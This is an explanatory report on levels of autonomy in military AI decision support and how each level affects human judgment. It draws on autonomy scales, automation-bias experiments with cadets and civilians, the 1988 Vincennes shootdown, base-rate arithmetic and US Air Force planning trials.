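# Levels of autonomy in military AI decision support and what happens to human judgment at each

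## What are the five levels, and what does it mean to compress judgment?

An AI decision support system is software that collects or sorts information, makes predictions, or recommends actions to help a person make a military decision. One system may search hours of drone video for vehicles, while another may draft plans for a commander's staff. AI systems are the newest kind of computerized decision support tool. According to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such tools do not make decisions themselves but often significantly influence the people who do.

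On paper, decision support systems differ from autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The difference matters less than it may seem, because the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that both affect the human role in targeting decisions. Zhou and Greipl (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way decision support systems work can make it harder for a person to exercise judgment at all.

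Military AI ranges from programs that sort photographs to weapons that find and attack targets on their own. These systems are usually described by their level of autonomy, which is how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does without a person's decision. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a pair of short essays, divides this range into five levels and identifies a particular danger to human judgment at each. Elise Annett and James Giordano both work at the US National Defense University, but the views are their own and not the government's. They argue that as autonomy rises, judgment moves away from the moment of action rather than disappearing, and that something different compresses it at each level.

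### The targeting cycle

Much of the dispute over these systems concerns targeting, the process by which armed forces find, check, approve, strike and assess a target. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the targeting cycle into six phases. First, commanders settle what they want to achieve. Second, their staffs develop and prioritize targets. Third, the staffs analyse which capabilities suit each target. Fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. Fifth, units plan and carry out the mission. Sixth, the staff assess what the strike did, which informs the next round.

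The cycle has no set length, and a headquarters can spend weeks on a bridge. It has to work faster on a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. For targets like this, armed forces use a shorter sequence called dynamic targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) list its steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and NATO (2016) adds "exploit" between the last two. Fixing a target means establishing where and what it is. In a comment on the NATO text, Italy places positive identification in this step, before anyone tracks the object or picks a weapon for it, so an error there carries through every later step.

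According to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, armed forces often use AI to help identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate harm to nearby civilians. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of the field, describes the use of force as a complex, multi-layered process in which the AI system is one part. So the officer who approves a strike may never use the software that first flagged the target. Instead, the officer receives information that the software, an analyst and perhaps a second program have already filtered.

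### In, on and out of which loop?

People often describe the human role in terms of "the loop". A person is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can watch and stop actions, and out of the loop if they have no part in the actions while they happen. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a Principles into Practice training card for British defence project teams, lists further variants. A person "over" the loop has strategic oversight but less detailed control, and may have too little information to know when to step in. Someone "beside" it works with the machine as a partner, and someone "after" it reviews the results.

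These phrases only mean something once the speaker has said which loop they are describing. Principles into Practice uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991, long before the present wave of AI. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out how to intercept it. A human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the final guidance to the target.

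Whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on how much of the operation the loop covers. If it covers a whole air campaign, every weapon in the campaign has a human in the loop, because somebody ordered the campaign, but almost no guided weapon does if the loop covers only the last half-second of flight. A government that promises a human in the loop has therefore promised little until it says which decision the human makes. Human involvement can also change during an operation, so a label that fits at take-off may be wrong an hour later.

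### From ten steps to five levels

Engineers wanted something finer than three prepositions well before armies did. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the day, so the two engineers looked at ways of sharing the work between operator and computer. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the scale in the condensed form that most later authors use. In plain words, its steps are:

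1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then has to inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it selects to do so.
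10. It acts and ignores the person.

The loop phrases map fairly well onto these steps. Up to step five, a person is in the loop. At step six, the person is on the loop, with limited time to intervene. From step seven onwards, the person is out of the loop, at least for that action, and the steps differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

The condensed list omits much of the original table, which ran to three pages and, as Johnson and colleagues point out, kept the human's functions (asking for options, approving an action) in a separate column from the computer's (finding options, selecting one, starting the action, reporting back). Its title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan and Verplank were grading one decision at a time, not whole vehicles or headquarters, and Sheridan later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

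Sheridan returned to the problem two decades later in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A surveillance system might acquire images with no human help, do half of the analysis and leave the choice and the action to people. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automating part of a task changes the human work that remains and may add new coordination work. For that reason they made the effect on human performance the first test of any design, ahead of the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

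More scales have appeared since. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, found coarse ones with five levels, such as the car industry's scale for self-driving, and fine ones with ten. Some researchers reject the idea of ranking systems by level altogether. Annett and Giordano use five levels and add columns of claims about how the machine at each level affects the mind of the person working with it. The table below rewords theirs.

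| Level | What the system does | Human role | Effect on thinking | Risk | Engagement they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly | The person gets help but keeps control of the analysis | Too much confidence in results because data produced them | Interpret the output and check it |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts outcomes, shapes courses of action | Holds the main authority, with built-in reliance on the system | Framing colours perception before deliberation begins | Fewer options in view; bias enters early | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
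| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | The person hands over mental work and engages less deeply | Passive monitoring; machine-driven action comes to seem normal | Set points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and executes actions alone within defined missions | Exercises authority beforehand, in design and authorization | Apparent reliability breeds deference | Diffusion of responsibility over the system's whole life | Ethical limits built into the system; a structure of accountability |
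| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex environments | Strategic oversight, away from the moment of execution | Human judgment is absent from the point of action | Nobody can say who caused what; escalation; unclear command | Institutional control, validation before deployment, limits in doctrine |

Several of these terms have settled meanings. A course of action is one of several military plans offered to a commander. A framing effect is a change in a person's choice caused by how the options are selected, ordered or described. Passive monitoring means watching a system run without independently checking what it does. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when so many people share a decision that none feels, or can be held, responsible for the whole. The point of action is the moment a decision takes effect, such as the release of a weapon.

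The table's first two levels concern information and choice, and its last three concern execution. It has no separate row for the fifth step of Sheridan and Verplank's older scale, in which the machine acts only once a person has approved. A console where an officer approves each strike before the software sends out the orders therefore falls somewhere between levels 2 and 3. The boundary between levels 1 and 2 is also unclear, since the assistive system already makes recommendations.

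A larger ambiguity is what counts as keeping the human involved. Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what the system produces, either at the point of decision or "through upstream design authority". If design authority is enough, a level 5 system could meet the definition as long as its designers had done their work well. Yet Annett and Giordano also lament that human influence shrinks just when it matters most. The two positions are compatible only if authority exercised months earlier can substitute for judgment at the point of decision, and they do not argue that it can.

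The university's repository describes the first essay as a commentary. The two essays total a few pages, report no experiments and list no references. Annett and Giordano write that the shift towards autonomy has "measurable cognitive effects", but they give no measurements. The table is best read as five hypotheses about people, each of which other researchers may already have tested in aviation, medicine or war.

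### Four things that can shrink

Compressing judgment means reducing the time, options, information or authority a person has for weighing a decision before action follows. Annett and Giordano use the word without defining it, and they shift from one of these losses to another. The four are worth distinguishing because they have different causes and remedies. For example, giving a person more time does not restore an option that the software never displayed.

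Annett and Giordano tie the loss of time less firmly to any one level than the other losses. In their first essay, it appears when the person becomes a supervisor rather than a decision-maker. Operators still have the authority to decide, but the speed and complexity of operations leave them less time to reflect. This fits level 3 best. In the second essay, they argue that AI reduces friction, the ordinary drag on any military operation, which used to force people to pause and to answer for what they were doing. They don't specify the levels at which this happens. At level 5, no time for deliberation remains because no person is present to deliberate.

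Options are narrowed mainly at level 2. A commander who picks from a ranked list makes a real choice, but the options were narrowed before the commander saw them. Annett and Giordano say that early intelligence and surveillance systems have shown this happening before any human review starts, though they do not name the systems.

People lose information in two ways. At level 2, the software filters and ranks information, so some facts never reach the person. At level 3, the screen may show everything, but the person takes in less of it because they have left the mental work to the machine. Annett and Giordano describe a further loss, which they do not assign to a level, that affects the last phase of the targeting cycle. If people judge a strike's effects using the same data system that informed the strike, they infer the outcome instead of observing it. A truck wrongly labelled as a launcher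 is then recorded as a destroyed launcher.

Through level 3, authority stays, at least formally, with the person at the point of action. At level 4 it moves to the people who design the system and authorize its missions. At level 5 the people in charge keep only strategic oversight. Somebody still sets the limits, so authority is transferred as much as it is lost. But Annett and Giordano argue that spreading it over designers, commanders and operators makes it harder to say whose decision it was.

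They assign none of the four losses to level 1, where the person keeps control of the analysis and the only danger is overconfidence. If experiments showed that even assistive software changes what people decide, the table would understate the problem at this level.

Software can also restore some of the room for judgment that it removes. A system that spots a launcher ten minutes sooner gives the commander ten more minutes to decide. Annett and Giordano acknowledge that autonomy can reduce some human errors and relieve mental overload, but they argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. Whether a given headquarters ends up with more or less room for judgment therefore has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the level of autonomy.

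### One vehicle at five levels

An invented case helps show how the levels differ. A surveillance drone films a long truck under a tarpaulin, parked beside a farm track eight kilometres behind the front line. It may be a missile launcher or a civilian truck carrying irrigation pipe. Launchers move soon after they fire, so waiting could endanger people on the drone's own side. But a strike could kill a civilian driver.

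Even allies disagree about how to weigh doubt. Under draft wording in NATO targeting doctrine, forces who are unsure whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action would have to presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation, holding that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one might require more certainty than combat allows.

At **Level 1**, the software detects the truck, draws a box around it, and pulls up last week's pictures of the same track. An analyst checks the pictures for the stabilizing legs that a launcher would need and decides what the vehicle probably is. The commander chooses whether to strike, and an artillery crew fires. An identifiable person is responsible for each step after the software's. The danger is that the box on the screen can look like a finding before the analyst has made one.

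At **Level 2**, the software also classifies the truck, labelling it "launcher, 78 per cent". It ranks the truck third among forty possible targets and offers three courses of action: shell it now, send an armed drone in ten minutes, or keep watching. The analyst can dispute the label, the commander chooses what to do, and a crew carries it out. The commander can still ask a liaison officer whether the local farmers own such a truck, but the software doesn't list that as an option.

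**Level 3.** An armed drone follows the truck by itself, adjusts its route to keep the vehicle in range and begins an attack once the label has stayed above a set threshold for a minute. The machine does the noticing, classifying, choosing within the bounds and acting. An operator watching six such drones has thirty seconds to call off the attack, and the previous forty attacks all looked correct. The same headquarters could run the tracking this way and still reserve the strike for a commander. A single level cannot describe that mixture, but Parasuraman and colleagues' four separate grades can.

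**Level 4.** The evening before, a commander authorized the system to attack missile launchers inside a marked area between two and six in the morning, but never within 300 metres of a listed building. At 3.40 the system finds the truck, matches it to the launcher category and strikes. No person saw the truck before the strike. Several groups of people made choices that led to it, including the engineers who selected the images used to train the system to recognize launchers, the officials who approved the threshold and the commander who drew the area, but none of them chose to attack this particular truck.

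**Level 5.** The order is broader still: stop the enemy from firing missiles across the whole sector. The system moves its own sensors, infers from traffic patterns that trucks of this type are supplying launchers, and begins to attack them, with or without a pipe. It has chosen the category of target as well as the individual vehicle. Its commanders set the aim and the outer limits some time earlier, and they find out that trucks have become targets when they read the log or when the other side responds.

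## Does an assistive system change what people decide (level 1)?

At level 1, the software might draw a box around a truck under a tarpaulin, which the analyst is free to ignore. Experiments show that optional advice leads people to reverse some decisions that were correct, and that people also reject advice that would have corrected their mistakes. These findings suggest a bigger problem than overconfidence, the only danger Annett and Giordano see at this level. Published rates of people deferring to a machine range from under 4 per cent to 67 per cent, largely because researchers have counted different things, so it is hard to say how often either error happens.

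Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software boxes a truck full of irrigation pipe, and the analyst reports a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software gave no alert. The software might fail to box a launcher under some trees, and the analyst moves on to the next picture. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because there is no alert to prompt a review.

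Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice when it is correct. An analyst who has dismissed twenty false boxes in a morning may dismiss the twenty-first, which contains a real launcher. The same person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias in a single shift, or neither, so a low rate of automation bias does not prove that someone is using the software well.

### Ten seconds to name an aircraft

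The most direct military test is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared future US Army officers with civilians of similar age and education. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point to take an online survey, and 236 completed it. The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or younger from an earlier survey in nine countries, all of whom had attended university.

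Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. They could tell by three features, which were the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

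Participants gave a first answer and then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and they randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

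The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, where a participant could in principle check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials counted (20 of 516), and the civilians did this in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). By the paper's count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials.

Neither the cadets nor the civilians changed their answers significantly more often when the adviser was called an AI than when it was called a human analyst, so some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice of any kind. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two almost alike.

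### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues also give a second, higher pair of rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians. These come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. They are higher mainly because the model covers only trials in which the AI was wrong. The 516 cadet trials in the first count also include those in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice.

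A rough check confirms this. Right and wrong advice were equally likely, so the AI was wrong in about 258 of the 516 cadet trials. Twenty errors in 258 trials is 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0 per cent. Both are close to the adjusted estimates, so the adjustment changed very little. The higher pair of figures is the relevant one for what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

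The 45 per cent figure for algorithm aversion is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number expected for all trials with AI advice. The 702 civilians each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the design would produce about 1,560 such trials. They report 1,592. For cadets, the expected number is 524 and they report 516.

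The totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds the participant was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If the paper counted these rounds as rejections of correct advice, its figure doesn't measure how often people refused a correction they needed, and the true rate could be higher or lower. The paper's conclusion that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice depends on the same count, so it needs a new analysis before anyone bases policy on it.

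### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were more enthusiastic about its uses, but more doubtful about its accuracy. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, the civilians leaned towards agreeing and the cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing.

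The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who barely beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. In the statistical model, only belonging to the West Point group predicted who would follow wrong advice. Practice score and background in AI did not, although a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The study found a difference between the two groups but not its cause, and whether training can produce the same difference in other soldiers is a separate question.

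The earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), suggests that knowledge of AI has a more complicated effect on how people use its advice. It gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, though the Chinese and Russian samples included only city-dwellers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience followed it too readily, and this excess trust levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a soldier worse at using AI advice. However, the survey has little data on the most knowledgeable people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered its factual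 questions about AI correctly.

The West Point result is limited evidence about officers at war. The cadets were volunteers from one academy who received a small bonus on their course mark, and they made only 20 of the errors in question. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little. The first point is fair, but the experiment also measures willingness to believe a machine, which three years of chatbots could have raised or lowered.

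The design also leaves out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the AI gave no alert, since participants always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer. Participants without advice could not revise their answers, so the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more alarming figures from two experiments, one in a laboratory with a university sample of 135 people and one online with 423. Participants played a drone operator. They saw eight greyscale pictures of places one after another, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol showing whether it contained enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant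 had to say which symbol it had carried.

A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions warned that mistakes could kill children. The robot introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision belonged to the participant. Participants did not know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

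When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident in it. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. They reversed the decision about firing at similar rates. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, and across all trials accuracy fell by about half as much.

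The robot's appearance mattered very little. A life-sized humanoid had no more influence than a projection of one. Online, people reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1 per cent when the machine's verdict appeared in a plain text box, which is closer to military software.

These results are much worse than those from West Point partly because, again, the researchers counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues report reversals only for trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn and colleagues' figures for wrong advice include trials in which the AI repeated a mistake the participant had already made, leaving nothing to reverse. If first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate as during practice, roughly one in nine cadets and one in three civilians who had been right gave way to wrong advice.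 This rough estimate closes a good part of the gap between the two civilian samples. The robot's random disagreements were also sometimes correct, so some of Holbrook's reversals were improvements.

The tasks also differed. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so they could not check it again. They also never learned whether their earlier answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's answers were guesses.

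Giving way to the robot in these conditions may not be irrational. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and those who gave way had been less confident than those who held firm. Participants in the online experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than they were. A person who believes that should defer to the robot, but these participants were mistaken to believe it without evidence.

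Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task bears no resemblance to real military identification, and their numbers are not estimates of a targeting cell's error rate. The experiments do show that advice influences people most when they have little else to go on. Analysts also most want help in that situation, for example with a blurred image from a drone that has since left the area.

Both sets of experiments probably overstate how independent people's judgment is, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. An analyst using an assistive system usually sees the box and the truck at the same time, and so has no first answer to defend.

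### Did the crew of the Vincennes reject a correct machine?

People trust machines more in some kinds of decisions than in others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others were happy to use the system for information but not for moral guidance. These comments suggest that aversion depends partly on what the machine is advising about, although people who say they distrust a machine may still follow it.

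Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case in which aversion killed people. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people aboard. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this account.

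The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. It was in the air for seven minutes. The ship's recordings show that the airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its assigned air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. But the crew in the ship's operations room came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

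The F-14 label came from a genuine signal that probably belonged to another aircraft. An operator sent an electronic identification query to the approaching plane and saw a military code. His equipment picked up signals from one patch of airspace at a time, and he had to move that patch by hand to follow a target. According to the inquiry, he left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have been transmitting. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. He trusted a machine's reading and attached it to the wrong plane, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion.

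The reports of a descent are harder to explain. One crew member repeatedly called out a falling altitude although his console would have shown a rising one. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already expect. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed the reports on without checking his own console. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

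Aegis had correct data about the flight but had not identified it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked. The crew had to make that judgment, and they had first listed the plane as "unknown-assumed enemy".

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Fogarty's superiors disagreed with each other about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the error was decisive, because an attacking aircraft could have been at the plane's actual height and the captain had so little time.

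Another explanation of the altitude reports would put more of the blame on the equipment. *The Vicennes incident*, a later analysis of the inquiry's unclassified data, explores whether the crew confused the computer-assigned track numbers of the airliner and another aircraft. The inquiry found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's final number, 4131, during the period in question. But the inquiry's timeline shows that the ship had first listed the airliner as 4474, and about five minutes later an operator who called up 4474 got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. A crew member who used the old number could have read out that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

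On either explanation, the Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nobody considered a recommendation from Aegis and rejected it. The correct altitude was available on several consoles, but the captain heard a wrong one from people he had good reason to trust.

### When should an analyst believe a flag?

In the experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Even an accurate modern system's flags can be wrong that often if the thing it looks for is rare.

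In a hypothetical case, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software detects 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The software has classified 9,891 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 99 per cent. But only 90 of the 189 vehicles it flagged, or 48 per cent, are launchers. An analyst who takes "99 per cent accurate" to mean that a flagged vehicle is almost certainly a launcher will be wrong about more than half of them.

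The cause is the base rate, the share of launchers among all the vehicles. There are 99 times as many other vehicles as launchers, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. If the same software is used on a road where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, it produces 900 true flags and 90 false ones, and a flag is right 91 per cent of the time. If only ten of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a flag is right about 8 per cent of the time. An analyst who is shown only the software's general accuracy cannot tell which of these situations applies.

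Rejecting every flag would discard 90 real launchers, so the analyst has to check each one, and the value of the check depends on how independent it is. Suppose two analysts both keep all 90 true flags. One looks at each truck afresh and rejects 80 of the 99 false flags, so 83 per cent of the remaining flags are right. The other is swayed by the box and rejects only 30 false flags, so 57 per cent of the remaining flags are right. Both headquarters could report that a human had reviewed every target, so such a report would not show how independent the review was.

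The ten launchers that the software missed are among 9,811 unflagged vehicles, and no analyst can recheck all of those as carefully as the flagged ones. The software in effect determines which vehicles nobody will examine, even though it formally makes no decisions.

Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but it might also make people check less. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reduced attention after a long run of correct results becomes more serious at level 3, where the machine also acts.

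Taking the software away may not restore independent judgment either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI that consistently misjudged those with a 40/60 mix. After the AI was withdrawn, they kept making the same mistake, and in one experiment their errors did not fall at all. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous 50/50 images. The task was not military, but an analyst who has spent months with software that mistakes pipe trucks for launchers could keep making that mistake after the software is switched off.

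## How does a list of recommended options shape the choice (level 2)?

At level 2, the software ranks options and drafts courses of action for a commander. Annett and Giordano claim that this affects people's perception before they start to deliberate. Classic psychology experiments and simple arithmetic both make this plausible, but there is little evidence from military staffs. The US Air Force has repeatedly tested AI-written plans. Its officials have reported how fast the software worked and how many of its plans were workable, but not whether officers considered any plans besides the software's.

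An article in E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions are the output of a process, so software that takes part in the process shapes the result even if a person makes the final choice. The article compares this to cooking, where using chilli powder instead of nutmeg produces a different dinner no matter who eats it.

### How the software builds the list

Suppose an advisory system has labelled the truck under the tarpaulin a probable missile launcher and is preparing options for the commander.

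The system starts by filtering data. It can use only the sources its designers connected to it, such as drone video and radio intercepts. A liaison officer may have written in an email that local farmers are laying irrigation pipe this week, but the system doesn't read that email, so it never proposes calling the village to ask about the truck. This is an error of omission in which the system leaves out an option rather than an object.

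Next, the system scores the plans it has generated. In the invented table below, it marks each plan out of 100 for speed, likely success and civilian safety, then combines the marks into two weighted totals. The first weights speed at 50 per cent, success at 30 and civilian safety at 20. The second swaps the weights for speed and civilian safety.

| Plan | Speed | Likely success | Safety of civilians | Total, speed first | Total, safety first |
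|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an armed drone in ten minutes | 70 | 85 | 70 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Shell the truck now | 90 | 70 | 40 | 74 | 59 |
| Watch for an hour, then decide | 20 | 80 | 95 | 53 | 75.5 |

The system then drops every plan that scores below 60. The commander never sees the option of watching for an hour under the first set of weights, or the option of shelling the truck under the second, even though the facts about the truck are the same. Whoever set the weights decided how much an hour's delay matters compared with a farmer's life, probably months earlier and without this truck in mind.

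The order of the remaining plans can matter too. People tend to start from the first value or option they see and adjust too little from it, which is called anchoring. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A ranking is relevant to the decision, so a commander has good reason to give the top plan some weight. But the commander risks judging the other plans only by how they differ from it.

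Finally, the system's wording of the options can affect the choice. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions gave the number of lives saved, 72 per cent chose the programme that would save 200 people for certain. When the descriptions gave the number of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the same programme, now worded as 400 certain deaths. Software could likewise describe the truck as 78 per cent likely to be a launcher or 22 per cent likely to be something else, and people may respond differently to the two descriptions.

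The 78 per cent can also seem more precise than it is. At best, it means that 78 of every 100 vehicles with this score are launchers, which describes the group and not this particular truck. Even that share changes with the base rate of launchers. The totals in the table can mislead in the same way. With speed first, the drone beats shelling by half a point, but shelling would score higher if the drone's mark for civilian safety were 65 instead of 70, a difference well within the error of a guess.

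Tversky and Kahneman's participants were civilians who weren't controlling weapons, and the West Point cadets judged one recommendation at a time. Neither set of results shows how a ranked list affects an officer, and it is still unknown how strongly these effects act on a trained staff.

### What if the best plan is not on the list?

Omission differs from the other effects because a commander can't correct it by thinking harder about the list. Suppose there are 40 feasible plans for stopping the enemy's missile launches, and one is the best. The system displays three, and over many such problems the best plan is among them 80 per cent of the time. A commander who always picks the best displayed plan will choose the best overall plan 80 per cent of the time. A more realistic commander, who picks the best displayed plan nine times in ten, will choose the best overall plan only 72 per cent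 of the time.

That commander misses the best plan 28 times in every 100. In 20 of those cases the system never displayed it, and in the other eight the commander overlooked it. Better training, more sleep or another hour to study the screen could prevent at most those eight misses. If the system displayed the best plan 90 per cent of the time, the same commander would choose it 81 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the faultless commander did with the original system (80 per cent).

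Displaying more plans may not help. Suppose a list of ten includes the best plan 95 per cent of the time, but a hurried commander recognizes it only 70 per cent of the time when it is listed. The commander then chooses the best plan in about 67 per cent of cases, which is worse than with a list of three.

Whether narrowing the options is harmful depends on how the machine's list compares with the one people would have made without it. In the example, three plans picked at random from the 40 would include the best one only 7.5 per cent of the time, so a system that includes it 80 per cent of the time is very useful. If a staff working by hand produced three plans that included the best one half the time, the realistic commander would choose it in 45 per cent of cases.

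Missing the best plan does little harm if the second best is nearly as good. The harm is much greater when every plan on the list rests on the same mistake. If all three plans wrongly assume that the truck is a launcher, choosing carefully among them won't save the driver.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested advisory software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, teams of programmers, most from private companies, build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

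The first experiment, in April 2025, dealt with what could be done about a given object, from attacking it to rescuing or resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official account. The battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools, then similar scenarios with them, and decided seven times faster on average with the tools. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the people had, with errors "on par with human error". Practice may explain part of the gain, because the battle managers always used the tools second.

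In July 2025, DASH 2 moved on to matching weapons with targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain in speed at 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put it at 400-fold. The reporter based that figure on Major General Robert Claude's statement that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds.

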